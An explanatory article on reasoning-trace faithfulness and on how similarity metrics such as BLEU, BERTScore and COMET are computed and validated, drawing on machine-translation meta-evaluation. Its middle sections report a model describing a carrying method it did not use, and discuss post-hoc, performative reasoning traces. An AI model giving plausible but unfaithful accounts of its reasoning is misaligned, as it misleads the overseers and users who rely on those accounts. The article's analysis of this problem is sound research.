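# Can embedding similarity scores tell a faithful reasoning trace from a plausible imitation?

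## Reasoning traces, faithfulness and similarity scores

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It often answers hard questions better if it writes out some working first. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. It can be a few sentences or, in current models, thousands of words. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the query, the trace and the answer. The query includes the question and any documents that come with it.

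A reasoning trace reads like an explanation, with steps in ordinary language that lead to the answer, whether or not the model reached the answer that way. If it didn't, the trace is only the sort of thing a person might write when showing their working. Researchers with too many traces to read often use a similarity score, which measures how closely each trace resembles some other text they already trust. It is far from obvious that such a score can tell a faithful trace from an imitation, since a good imitation also resembles a faithful trace.

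### Why people score traces

The most familiar reason to examine reasoning traces is to grade models. A right answer doesn't prove that a model reasoned correctly, because the model can guess it, remember it from its training text, or reach it through mistakes that cancel out. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can learn little from answers alone about what a model did on a particular problem, and that they should grade the steps as well.

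Scores also help people choose between traces. A developer can have a model attempt the same problem many times, score the attempts and keep the best, or score half-finished attempts and drop the unpromising ones early. Developers can also use scores to select which of a larger model's traces a small model should learn from. With a million traces, a program usually makes the selection.

Some developers show users a summary instead of the raw trace, and researchers reword traces for experiments. In both cases, somebody has to check that the new version kept what mattered in the old one. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a trace about light and sound beside a paraphrase of it. The original goes through the differences between light and sound, concludes that the only similarity is that both are waves, and picks choice (C). The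 paraphrase keeps nearly all of the subject matter, including the waves, the vacuum and the speeds, but it ends on a general remark about similarities and differences and leaves out the last step of the argument, where the original picks an answer.

Finally, a score can serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program rewards some more than others, and the model learns to produce whatever is rewarded. Several groups base part of the reward on resemblance to a reference solution. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026), on models that answer questions about sound recordings, and *Chart-RVR* (2025), on models that read charts, both use embeddings for the comparison. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a cruder reward that counts shared words, and acknowledges that the count does not test whether the connections between those words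 make logical sense. A flaw in the score does more harm here than a wrong grade would, because the model learns from it.

### One sum, four properties

Take the sum 36 + 59, and three pieces of working that someone might hand in for it.

> *Carrying.* 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 95.

> *Dropped carry.* 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 = 8. The answer is 95.

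> *Rough sum.* The total is somewhere in the nineties. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The answer is 95.

All of the traces have the correct answer, but one can check that by reading only the last line, without looking at the reasoning above it.

A trace is *valid* when its steps follow from one another and from the question. Carrying is valid, and so is Rough sum if we grant the estimate it starts from. Dropped carry is invalid because its steps lead to 85 but it answers 95. We can check validity with arithmetic alone, without knowing who or what did the sum.

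A trace is *plausible* when it reads as a convincing route to the answer, whether or not the model took that route. The term comes from work on explaining the decisions of neural networks. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses it for how convincing an explanation is to people. Carrying is very plausible, since schools teach it. A reader in a hurry will miss the error in Dropped carry. Rough sum is valid, but a reader may still find it unconvincing. So plausibility depends partly on the reader, and a trace can be plausible or valid without being both.

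A trace is *faithful* when it states what led the model to its answer. Suppose two machines both print Carrying, word for word. One adds the columns as the text describes. The other looks up the total in a stored table of sums, then prints the column method because that is what its manual shows. The trace is faithful when it comes from the first machine and unfaithful when it comes from the second, but the text alone can't show which machine produced it.

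A faithful trace can contain bad reasoning. If a machine actually fails to carry when adding and prints "3 + 5 = 8, so the answer is 85", the trace is faithful because it shows how the machine got the wrong answer.

### Working written after the answer

A real language model has behaved much like the machine with the table. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes attempts to follow the computation inside one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, it answered 95. They found that it had used parallel paths. One approximated the total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the results then combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

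So the computation looked like Rough sum, and the explanation was Carrying. The explanation is valid and highly plausible, but the model wrote it after giving the answer. Anthropic suggests this might happen because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If so, the mismatch is unsurprising, since training on human explanations teaches a model to produce text that resembles them.

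Rough sum would be the more faithful version, though calling it simply faithful would go a little too far. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, and a three-sentence summary of that fraction leaves out even more. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that every explanation of a model is an approximation that loses something, and they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

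The model in the example explained itself only after answering, but a reasoning trace written before the answer can also come after the model has settled on it. Lanham and colleagues make this point about traces, and use the term *post-hoc reasoning* for reasoning that a model produces when its conclusion is already fixed. If the same request had asked for the working first, a model that can do the sum without any working may have effectively settled on 95 before writing "6 + 9", in which case the carrying that follows does not help produce the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call such an answer "pre-committed". A model can also commit itself partway through, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) distinguishes "load-bearing reasoning" from the plausible narration that a model may go on writing once it has its answer.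 Telling the two apart requires experiments on the model.

Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model might add the columns without writing out the steps, arrive at 95, and then write down exactly what it did. But if the answer will be 95 whatever the trace contains, the trace doesn't need to match the computation for the answer to be right, so a correct answer is no reason to expect that it does.

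This matters little for a sum, but Jacovi and Goldberg give a case where it would matter. A judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual reasons. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to show that judge, who would at least have some reason to doubt a clumsy one.

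### Matching a text and reflecting a computation

When someone reports that a rewritten trace is "close to the original", they are making a claim about *textual fidelity*, meaning how closely a rewritten or reconstructed trace matches the original text. Similarity scores are designed for this kind of comparison between two texts. Faithfulness, however, is a relation between a text and a computation. The terms sound alike, so it is easy to draw conclusions about faithfulness from results about textual fidelity.

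The sum shows how much textual fidelity and faithfulness can differ. A letter-for-letter copy of Claude's explanation has perfect textual fidelity but is exactly as unfaithful as the original. Replacing the explanation with Rough sum greatly reduces textual fidelity but improves faithfulness. A high score against an original trace is therefore evidence that the rewriting preserved the content. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the original was faithful, which the score can't establish.

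A better reference might be a text known to be a true account of what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think nobody has such texts. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, people cannot write a faithful reference. They can write down how they think the problem should be solved, but scoring against that rewards plausibility. This argument may be slightly too strong, since Anthropic's researchers learned something about how Claude added 36 and 59, and one could write a reference from what they learned. But they had to examine the model to learn it, which in 2025 took a few hours of work for a prompt of only tens of words. Anyone able to do that for every trace would hardly need a similarity score.

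Many papers call a trace "faithful" when it sticks to the question or to the documents supplied with it, though "grounded" would be a clearer word for this. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, the most common definition of faithfulness in work on reasoning is logical consistency with the query and the earlier steps. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a collection of traces with a label on every step, distinguishes "context faithfulness", where the supplied material supports a step, from "process faithfulness", where the trace reflects the model's own decision process. A step can have either without the other. If a model misreads 36 as 39, adds 59 and writes "39 + 59 = 98", the trace departs from the question but may accurately report what the model did.

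Lee and Hockenmaier list the process sense but classify it under coherence, because they consider a final answer unfaithful if the earlier steps do not support it. This criterion seems too weak, since the earlier steps in Carrying fully support 95, yet as far as Anthropic could see, Claude did not use them.

### References, embeddings and the precedent of translation

A similarity score compares the text being assessed, called the *candidate*, with the text it should resemble, called the *reference*. When the candidate is a reasoning trace, the reference might be a person's worked solution, a stronger model's trace, or the original version of a reworded trace.

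The simplest way to compare a candidate with a reference is to count the words they share, but this misses paraphrases. "Carry the one" and "move 1 to the tens column" describe the same step and have almost no words in common. An *embedding*, which is meant to avoid this problem, is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word, a sentence or a whole document. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, except that there are hundreds of them instead of two, and the network's training places texts that people use in similar ways close together. A candidate's score measures how near it is to the reference. No step in this method checks whether a text is true or logical. People use "6 + 9 = 15" and "6 + 9 = 16" in rather similar contexts, and only testing can show how far apart a given network places them.

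Machine translation is a useful precedent because researchers there have used similarity scores for decades and have faced the same difficulty with references. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!" If the reference is "We don't speak Italian", the faulty translation shares more words with it than "None of us speaks Italian" does, though the latter is an equally good translation. A usable score has to be high for good translations that differ from the reference and low for bad ones that resemble it.

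Reasoning has this difficulty too. Nwadike and colleagues observe that most problems have many possible solution paths, and even 36 + 59 has at least two. *Audio-DeepThinker* uses embedding similarity in its reward early in training and then drops it, on the grounds that it penalises traces that differ on the surface from the reference but follow equally valid logic.

Translation also has a long public record of testing. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual exercise on automatic metrics since 2007, according to *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). People rate a set of translations, the metrics score the same set, and the organisers measure how well the scores agree with the ratings. For most languages in the 2025 edition, professional translators wrote the reference translations from scratch. The organisers also accepted *reference-free* metrics, which judge a translation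 against the source sentence alone. The exercise continued in 2026, but WMT (2026) announced that its references would now be corrected machine translations or synthetic texts.

The precedent is limited by what human raters can see. A bilingual rater can read both the Italian and the English and judge whether one conveys the other. Someone rating a reasoning trace sees the question and the trace, and can judge whether the steps are sound and convincing, but can't check them against the computation that produced the answer because it isn't shown.

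## How similarity scores are computed

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) sorts similarity scores by how they compare two texts: some count shared runs of words, some count the edits needed to turn one text into the other, some match embeddings, and some learn the comparison from data. To compare these methods, suppose the reference is "x equals 9" and the candidate is "x equals 7". Two of the three words match, but the answers differ.

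### Counting shared words and characters

Overlap metrics count *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. "x equals 7" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams ("x equals" and "equals 7") and one 3-gram. *Precision* is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. Extra material in the candidate lowers precision, and missing material lowers recall.

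BLEU, long the standard metric in machine translation, uses precision. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the precision for n-grams of length n. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating a good word. BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, a candidate could get high precision by consisting of a few safe words. It equals 1 when the candidate is longer than the reference, and otherwise $e^{1-r/c}$, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate. The output runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

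For "x equals 7", $p_1$ is 2/3, $p_2$ is 1/2 and $p_3$ is 0, so the product is 0 and so is BLEU. Changing any word in a three-word sentence would also make BLEU 0, even changing "equals" to "is", so the zero doesn't reflect the importance of the digit. BLEU normally adds up its counts over a whole test set, where a zero is unlikely, and people use a smoothed version to score single sentences.

Word counts can also miss a reversal of meaning. Zhang and colleagues point out that BLEU only mildly penalises a candidate that turns "A because B" into "B because A". For example, if A and B are ten words each and no word occurs twice, the reversed candidate matches all 21 words, 18 of the 20 2-grams, 16 of the 19 3-grams and 14 of the 18 4-grams, which gives a BLEU score of 0.88.

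The metrics in *ROUGE* (2004) compare machine summaries with summaries that people wrote. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall is

$$R_L = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\text{candidate}, \text{reference})}{\text{number of words in the reference}}$$

If the reference is "carry the 1 then add the tens" and the candidate is "carry 1 and add the tens", the longest common subsequence is "carry 1 add the tens". That is five of the reference's seven words, so recall is 0.71. For "x equals 7" against "x equals 9", recall is 0.67.

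Sometimes a researcher wants to detect shared words. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this recall formula in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* to catch sentences in a model's reasoning that merely copy its answer. They chose not to compare meanings because useful reasoning should be close in meaning to the answer anyway.

The third common overlap metric, chrF, counts runs of characters instead of words, so "running" partly matches "run". The usual settings, listed on Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* page, use runs of up to six characters and weight recall more than precision. With spaces removed, "xequals7" and "xequals9" share seven of eight single characters, six of seven pairs, and so on down to two of three runs of six, for an average of 0.80. The same wrong answer scores 0.67 on ROUGE-L, and the gap comes entirely from "equals"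 having more letters than "7".

### One vector for the whole text

An *encoder* is a network that turns text into embeddings. It first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes an embedding, or vector, for each. In the simplest embedding metric, the encoder then combines these into a single vector for the whole text, often by averaging them. The score is the cosine of the angle between the candidate's vector a and the reference's vector b:

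$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling one of the vectors doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on direction. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

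Comparing one vector per trace takes little compute, and it handles paraphrase as well as the encoder does. But if two traces have a cosine of 0.93, nobody can tell which step lowered it from 1. The encoder also has to fit a trace of several thousand words into the same few hundred numbers it uses for a three-word equation. People use "x equals 7" and "x equals 9" in much the same contexts, so their vectors are likely to be close.

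### Matching token by token

BERTScore keeps a separate vector for each token. Zhang and colleagues take these vectors from BERT, an encoder trained to fill in missing words, or from a related model. The vectors depend on context, so "carry" has different vectors in "carry the 1" and "carry the shopping". BERTScore computes the cosine between every candidate token and every reference token, and pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. The matching is *greedy*, so several tokens can be paired with the same one.

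Suppose the candidate has n tokens and the reference has m, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between the candidate's token i and the reference's token j. Then recall, precision and F1 are

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{i} s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Recall is the average similarity between each token in the reference and its closest match in the candidate. Precision is calculated the same way, but starting from the candidate's tokens. F1 combines the two and is low when either is low.

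Here is the calculation for "x equals 7" against "x equals 9". The similarities are invented figures, not the output of a real encoder.

| Candidate token | x (reference) | equals (reference) | 9 (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | **0.98** | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| equals | 0.82 | **0.97** | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.78 | **0.93** |

Precision is the average of the largest numbers in each row, (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.93)/3 = 0.96. Recall is the average of the largest numbers in each column. These are the same three numbers here, so recall and F1 are also 0.96. The similarity between the two "x" tokens is slightly below 1 because their neighbours differ. "7" and "9" are a close match because both are single digits in the same place in the same kind of sentence.

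The wrong digit lowers the score only slightly because its own similarity is high, at 0.93, and the formula averages it with tokens that are nearly perfect. The effect is even smaller in longer traces. If one digit in a trace of n tokens scores 0.93 and all the others score 1, the average is 1 − 0.07/n, which is 0.977 for three tokens and 0.9998 for three hundred. In a real encoder the embeddings of neighbouring tokens would also shift a little, but the arithmetic would be much the same.

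A correct candidate can score lower than a wrong one. Suppose a model writes "x is nine", and the best matches are 0.96 for "x", 0.88 for "is" against "equals" and 0.90 for "nine" against "9". With these figures, which are also invented, the right answer scores 0.91 and the wrong one 0.96. The formula allows this because it has no term for whether a difference matters. Only measurement can show how often it happens with real encoders.

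The formula also ignores position, so a token can match any token in the other text. If each word had one fixed vector, "A because B" and "B because A" would get a perfect similarity score because they contain the same words. BERTScore relies on contextual vectors to prevent this, and Zhang and colleagues argue that training on surrounding text makes the vectors sensitive to order. That is reasonable for a clause or two, but it is much less clear that the vector for "95" in the last line of a long trace reflects whether the lines above it lead to 95.

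### Giving rare words more weight

An obvious repair is to make some tokens count for more. YiSi-1, from Lo (2019), in *YiSi*, whose title is the Cantonese word for "meaning", also compares texts through the cosines of token embeddings, but weights each one by how rare it is in the set of references. If there are N references and a token u occurs in $N_u$ of them, its weight is

$$w(u) = \log\left(1 + \frac{N + 1}{N_u + 1}\right)$$

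Precision and recall then become weighted averages. BERTScore has a similar weighting as an option.

Suppose there are 1,000 references, with "x" in 500 of them, "equals" in 400, and "7" and "9" in 50 each. The weights are 1.10 for "x", 1.25 for "equals" and 3.03 for either digit, so the digit accounts for more than half the total weight. With the similarities in the table, the score for the wrong answer falls from 0.96 to 0.95. It can't fall below 0.93 whatever the weights are, because a weighted average is never lower than its lowest value.

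In mathematical text, the weighting may even give important tokens less weight, since digits are among the most common tokens there. If "7" and "9" each occurred in 900 of the 1,000 references, their weight would be 0.75, the lowest of the three, and the score would rise to 0.964. Rarity is a decent guide to importance in news stories, where a rare word is often a name, but a poor guide in arithmetic.

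Lo combines precision P and recall R as

$$\text{YiSi} = \frac{P \cdot R}{\alpha P + (1 - \alpha) R}$$

and recommends α = 0.7 for evaluation, which favours recall. If a candidate has precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 because it leaves things out, F1 would give it 0.72 and YiSi gives it 0.67. A version of YiSi-1 also runs a parser that labels who did what to whom, and compares those roles. It comes closer than anything above to comparing structure, though only within sentences, and in Lo's experiments the roles had a weight of just 0.1 against 0.9 for the words.

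### Learning the score from human ratings

BLEURT, COMET and MetricX learn to score similarity from human ratings instead of using a fixed formula. Their developers start with a network already trained on language and add a final layer that outputs one number. They run the network on texts that people have rated, then adjust it to shrink the difference between its number and the human rating. This is *regression*, and the output is a prediction of the rating a person would give.

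The three metrics take different inputs. BLEURT encodes the candidate and the reference together. Lavie and colleagues describe COMET-22 as using three sentence embeddings, one each for the source text, the translation and the reference. Its developers trained it on ratings from the 2017 to 2019 WMT exercises and another set of rated translations. A related metric, COMETKiwi, does not use a reference.

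*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a much larger network, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The input is one text with labelled parts. In the paper's example, these are a Czech sentence, a British English reference ("It was like having felt a draught from a grave"), a translation that differs from the reference only in spelling "draught" as "draft", and a line naming the type of score to produce. The network computes a vector for each token, averages the vectors, and converts the average into a score.

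Juraska and colleagues trained the model in two stages, first on ratings that came mostly from non-experts, then on a mix of those ratings and scores based on errors that professional translators had marked. On the professionals' scale, a minor error generally adds 1 and a major error 5, so lower scores are better, and a long text with many errors can score above 25. They also added artificial examples of the kinds of bad translation that are rare in the ratings, such as a fluent translation of a different sentence.

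A learned metric could in principle penalise a wrong digit properly, because its output isn't an average of token similarities. If raters reliably marked a wrong figure as a major error, the network could learn to add 5 for it, however close the embeddings of "7" and "9" are. Whether it does depends on the ratings it was trained on, which for these metrics are human judgments of translations. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2019 that metrics trained on human judgments may generalise poorly to new domains. Reasoning traces are a new domain, since they have no source sentence in another language. Anyone using COMET-22 on a trace has to supply something else as the source, perhaps the question, and the network wasn't trained on such inputs.

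### Why 0.95 may not be high

BERTScore can theoretically range from −1 to 1, but in practice scores occupy only a small part of that range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, by Zhang, Kishore and Wu, reports that scores computed with RoBERTa-large, the default encoder for English, often fall between 0.85 and 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the shape of the encoder's learned space. A small example shows how this could work. The vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of each gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. If all of an encoder's vectors share a large common component, their cosines are all high, and differences in meaning show up only in the second decimal place. Greedy matching raises scores further because it pairs each token with the most similar token in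 the other text, and even two unrelated English sentences usually both contain "the" and a full stop.

*Baseline rescaling* stretches the band out again. The developers paired up a very large number of random sentences from the web, computed BERTScore for the pairs, and took the average as a baseline b, the score to expect from texts that have nothing to do with each other. The rescaled score is

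$$\text{rescaled} = \frac{\text{raw} - b}{1 - b}$$

After rescaling, texts no more alike than a random pair get about 0, and a perfect match still gets 1. The PyPI page for *BERTScore*, the developers' software, gives an example in which rescaling changes an F1 of 0.959 to 0.759. This implies that b is about 0.83, which would change a raw score of 0.95 to about 0.7. On a standard set of German-to-English translations, rescaling lowers the average from 0.9311 to 0.5758.

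Rescaling makes scores easier to read but adds no information, because it never changes the order in which a metric ranks candidates. With b at 0.83, each score's distance from 1 becomes about six times as large. The score in the invented example drops from 0.96 to 0.76, so the wrong digit now lowers it by 0.24. The harmless paraphrase drops from 0.91 to about 0.49 and still scores below the wrong answer.

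Leaving out rescaling is sometimes harmless for the same reason. Wang and colleagues use BERTScore without rescaling as part of a training reward, to score the line of dialogue a model produces rather than its reasoning. Their method then compares each attempt with other attempts at the same prompt by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. This would cancel out any baseline, provided no score fell below zero.

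When a paper reports that its rewritten traces have "a similarity of 0.95 with the originals", the meaning of that score depends on the encoder's baseline, which is the score it gives unrelated texts. With a baseline of 0.83, 0.95 is 0.70 of the way from unrelated to identical. It would be 0.92 of the way with a baseline of 0.40, and only 0.17 with a baseline of 0.94. The PyPI page lists support for about 130 models and advises users to report a code that records the model, layer, weighting and software version, since all of these can change the score.

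The published baselines are probably too low for reasoning traces because they come from random pairs of web sentences. Two traces about unrelated algebra problems share words like "so", "then" and "equals", most of their digits and much of their phrasing, so they should score well above a random web pair. To interpret a score of 0.95 between a trace and its reference, a researcher would want to compare it with the same trace's scores against the reference for a different problem and against a wrong solution to the same problem. Both scores are easy to compute, and the same check works for whole-text cosines, which have no official baseline.

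### Traces too long for the encoder

BERT, RoBERTa and several other common encoders were trained on texts of at most 512 tokens, including two special markers, which leaves 510 for the text itself. This limit hardly mattered for translation metrics, which were developed on single sentences. But *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) collected reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model whose traces are public, and they averaged about 6,130 tokens. That is roughly twelve times the limit, though the comparison is inexact because encoders split words differently.

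By default, the BERTScore software truncates both texts at the limit. For an average DeepSeek-R1 trace, it would compare the first 8 per cent with the first 8 per cent of the reference. Models often begin by restating the question and planning, so two traces for the same question may well start alike and differ later. The score is the same whether the missing 92 per cent is sound, wrong or blank. Truncation happens before any comparison, so someone who looks only at the scores could easily miss it.

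*Chunking* avoids cutting off text by splitting both texts into pieces and scoring the pieces, which then have to be matched. If they are paired by position, one extra paragraph early in the candidate shifts everything after it, so the metric compares different steps from then on. Some entrants in the 2025 WMT exercise, where the test passages were longer than in the past, aligned sentences first. Lavie and colleagues describe one system, SEGALE-QE, that splits the texts into sentences, matches each translated sentence with its source, and gives added or omitted sentences 25, a score for a very bad translation.

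This suits translation, because a translation normally says the same things as its source in the same order. A reasoning trace may use a different method from the reference, prove two lemmas in the opposite order, or abandon an attempt and start again. Under a rule like SEGALE-QE's, an extra check of the arithmetic would count as a serious error because no sentence in the reference matches it.

After chunking, either the chunks' scores or their embeddings are averaged. The average doesn't depend on the order of the chunks, so shuffling the pairs after they have been matched doesn't change the score. Averaging also dilutes a drop in any one score. If one step out of a hundred drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the mean falls by 0.0015. Another 2025 entrant, ROBERTA-LS, was trained on long passages made by joining short ones, with a length-weighted average of the short passages' ratings as the target.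 That is sensible for translation, since a passage with one bad sentence in a hundred is mostly a good translation, but one false step in a hundred may invalidate a proof.

Every statement in Dropped carry, one of the earlier traces for 36 + 59, is true on its own, including "3 + 5 = 8". The mistake lies only in how the statements connect, which a metric that scores sentences separately cannot measure. With the correct working as reference, such a metric would give the second sentence a lower score for differing, but it would also give a lower score to a harmless rewording.

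*Long-context encoders* remove the need to truncate traces. The BERTScore software supports XLNet, Longformer and BigBird, which accept longer inputs, and modern-bert-score, a more recent version of the metric, uses ModernBERT by default (*Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*). If the whole trace fits, the encoder can compute the vector for a late step with the early steps in its input. However, a whole-text embedding still compresses the entire trace into one vector, and greedy matching penalizes wrong tokens less as texts get longer. Comparing two traces of 6,130 tokens takes about 38 million cosines, and only the highest one for each token counts toward the score. A wrong "7" in the last line can therefore match a "7" anywhere in the reference instead of the "9" in the reference's last line, and a reference that long almost certainly contains a "7", perhaps in a rejected attempt.

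MetricX-25 can take the longest input because it is built on Gemma 3, which supports up to 128,000 tokens. Juraska and colleagues removed the old cap of 25 on its scores partly because WMT had moved to document-length passages, where errors add up. But a translation takes its sentence order from the source, so the translator is rarely at fault when one sentence doesn't follow from another. A network trained on translation ratings has therefore probably been trained on very few texts whose only error was of this kind.

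## How machine translation researchers test a metric

A similarity score's formula defines what the score computes, but not whether good texts get high scores. Translation researchers test that mainly through the yearly WMT exercise, which compares metrics' scores with people's ratings. They call this *meta-evaluation* because it evaluates a method of evaluation.

In 2025, according to Lavie and colleagues, about 20 systems translated the same texts for each of 16 language pairs. The organisers chose source texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate, and raters saw only the half whose translations differed most between systems. This saves money, because rating twenty near-identical translations reveals little. But the agreement figures come only from hard texts with varied translations, so a metric's agreement on ordinary texts could be higher or lower.

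### How people rate translations

In the early exercises, raters ranked up to five translations of the same sentence (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024, *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*). Later schemes give each translation its own score.

In *direct assessment* (DA), a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used bilingual raters who saw the source sentence but no reference translation. A rater who compares a translation with the reference is doing roughly what a similarity metric does, so the two could agree even where both are wrong.

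The error-based scores used to train MetricX, with their penalties of 1 and 5, come from *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). In MQM, raters also give each error a category, such as fluency or punctuation. In *error span annotation* (ESA), raters mark errors without categorizing them, then set an overall score on a slider, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. Raters used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025.

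The choice of rating scheme can reverse a result. Suppose one translation states the opposite of the source but is otherwise perfect, while another has six slightly awkward phrases. MQM gives them penalties of 5 and 6, so the translation with the opposite meaning ranks higher. An ESA rater, who scores with a slider, might well give that translation 30 and the awkward one 80. A metric that prefers the awkward translation would then agree with the ESA ranking but not the MQM one. Raters of reasoning traces have the same choice between counting flawed steps and judging the argument as a whole.

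Counting errors also produces many ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that in the 2022 English–German data, 53 per cent of the pairs of translations of the same source had equal MQM scores, mostly because neither translation had any errors. It argues that these ties should be taken seriously because MQM ratings come from expert translators, who are more reliable than the crowd workers behind many DA scores. Researchers who test a metric against MQM therefore have to decide how much credit to give it for recognising that two translations are equally good.

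### System level and segment level

At the *system level*, the organisers average each system's scores over the whole test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At the *segment level*, they run the same check on individual translations. Segments used to be single sentences but are now often paragraphs.

A metric can be good at comparing systems but bad at comparing translations of a single segment, because averaging cancels random error. Suppose system A's translation is 1 point better than system B's on every segment, and the metric's estimate of that gap has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a single segment, the metric scores the better translation higher 54 per cent of the time. Over 400 segments, the standard deviation of the average error shrinks to 10/√400 = 0.5 points, and the metric scores the better system higher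 98 per cent of the time.

The reverse happens when the error is small but always favours the same system. Suppose the gap between A and B averages 0.3 points in A's favour, again with a standard deviation of 10 points between passages. If a metric measures every gap exactly but adds 0.5 points to B's score each time, it ranks the wrong translation higher on only about 2 per cent of passages. But it puts B ahead by 0.2 points on average, so with enough passages it ranks the wrong system higher.

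For reasoning, a system-level evaluation compares how well two models reason, and a segment-level evaluation compares the quality of two traces for the same question. Selecting or rewarding individual traces depends on segment-level agreement, so a metric's good record at ranking whole systems is weak support for that use.

Segment-level results also depend on which translations the organisers compare. In some years they pooled all the translations, whatever their source. Perrella and colleagues point out that a metric could then get better results by giving lower scores to translations with many names, if sentences with many names are harder to translate. This would not help it choose between translations of one sentence, since they should all contain the same names. They recommend comparing only translations of the same source, and WMT now does so.

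### Measures of agreement

The history of WMT in Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise Accuracy*, is largely a history of replacing one measure of agreement with another. From 2014 to 2020 the main system-level measure was Pearson's correlation. If system i has a metric score $m_i$ and a human score $h_i$, with averages $\bar m$ and $\bar h$, it is

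$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the scores come to lying on a straight line.

One very bad system can dominate Pearson's r. If four good systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric gives them 73, 72, 71 and 70, the metric has the order exactly backwards and r is −1. Adding a broken system that gets 10 from both the human raters and the metric raises r to 0.997. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed that outlying systems also had an outsized effect on real metrics' correlations with human scores.

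**Pairwise accuracy** replaced it in 2021. Kocmi and colleagues argued that people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems, so a test should count how often the metric makes the right choice:

$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{\text{system pairs on which the metric and the people prefer the same system}}{\text{all system pairs}}$$

The five systems above form ten pairs. The metric is right on the four that include the broken system and wrong on the other six, so its accuracy is 0.4.

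The weakness of this measure is that it gives pairs of nearly equal systems the same weight as pairs of clearly different ones. Kocmi and colleagues had human ratings for 3,344 system pairs, but people's preferences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for only 1,717. The best metric's accuracy was 96.5 per cent on those pairs, against 83.4 per cent on the full set. Much of the apparent disagreement between the metric and people came from pairs on which people had no clear preference. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) adds that noise in the human ratings should, on average, make perfect accuracy unattainable, and recommends publishing an upper limit beside the scores.

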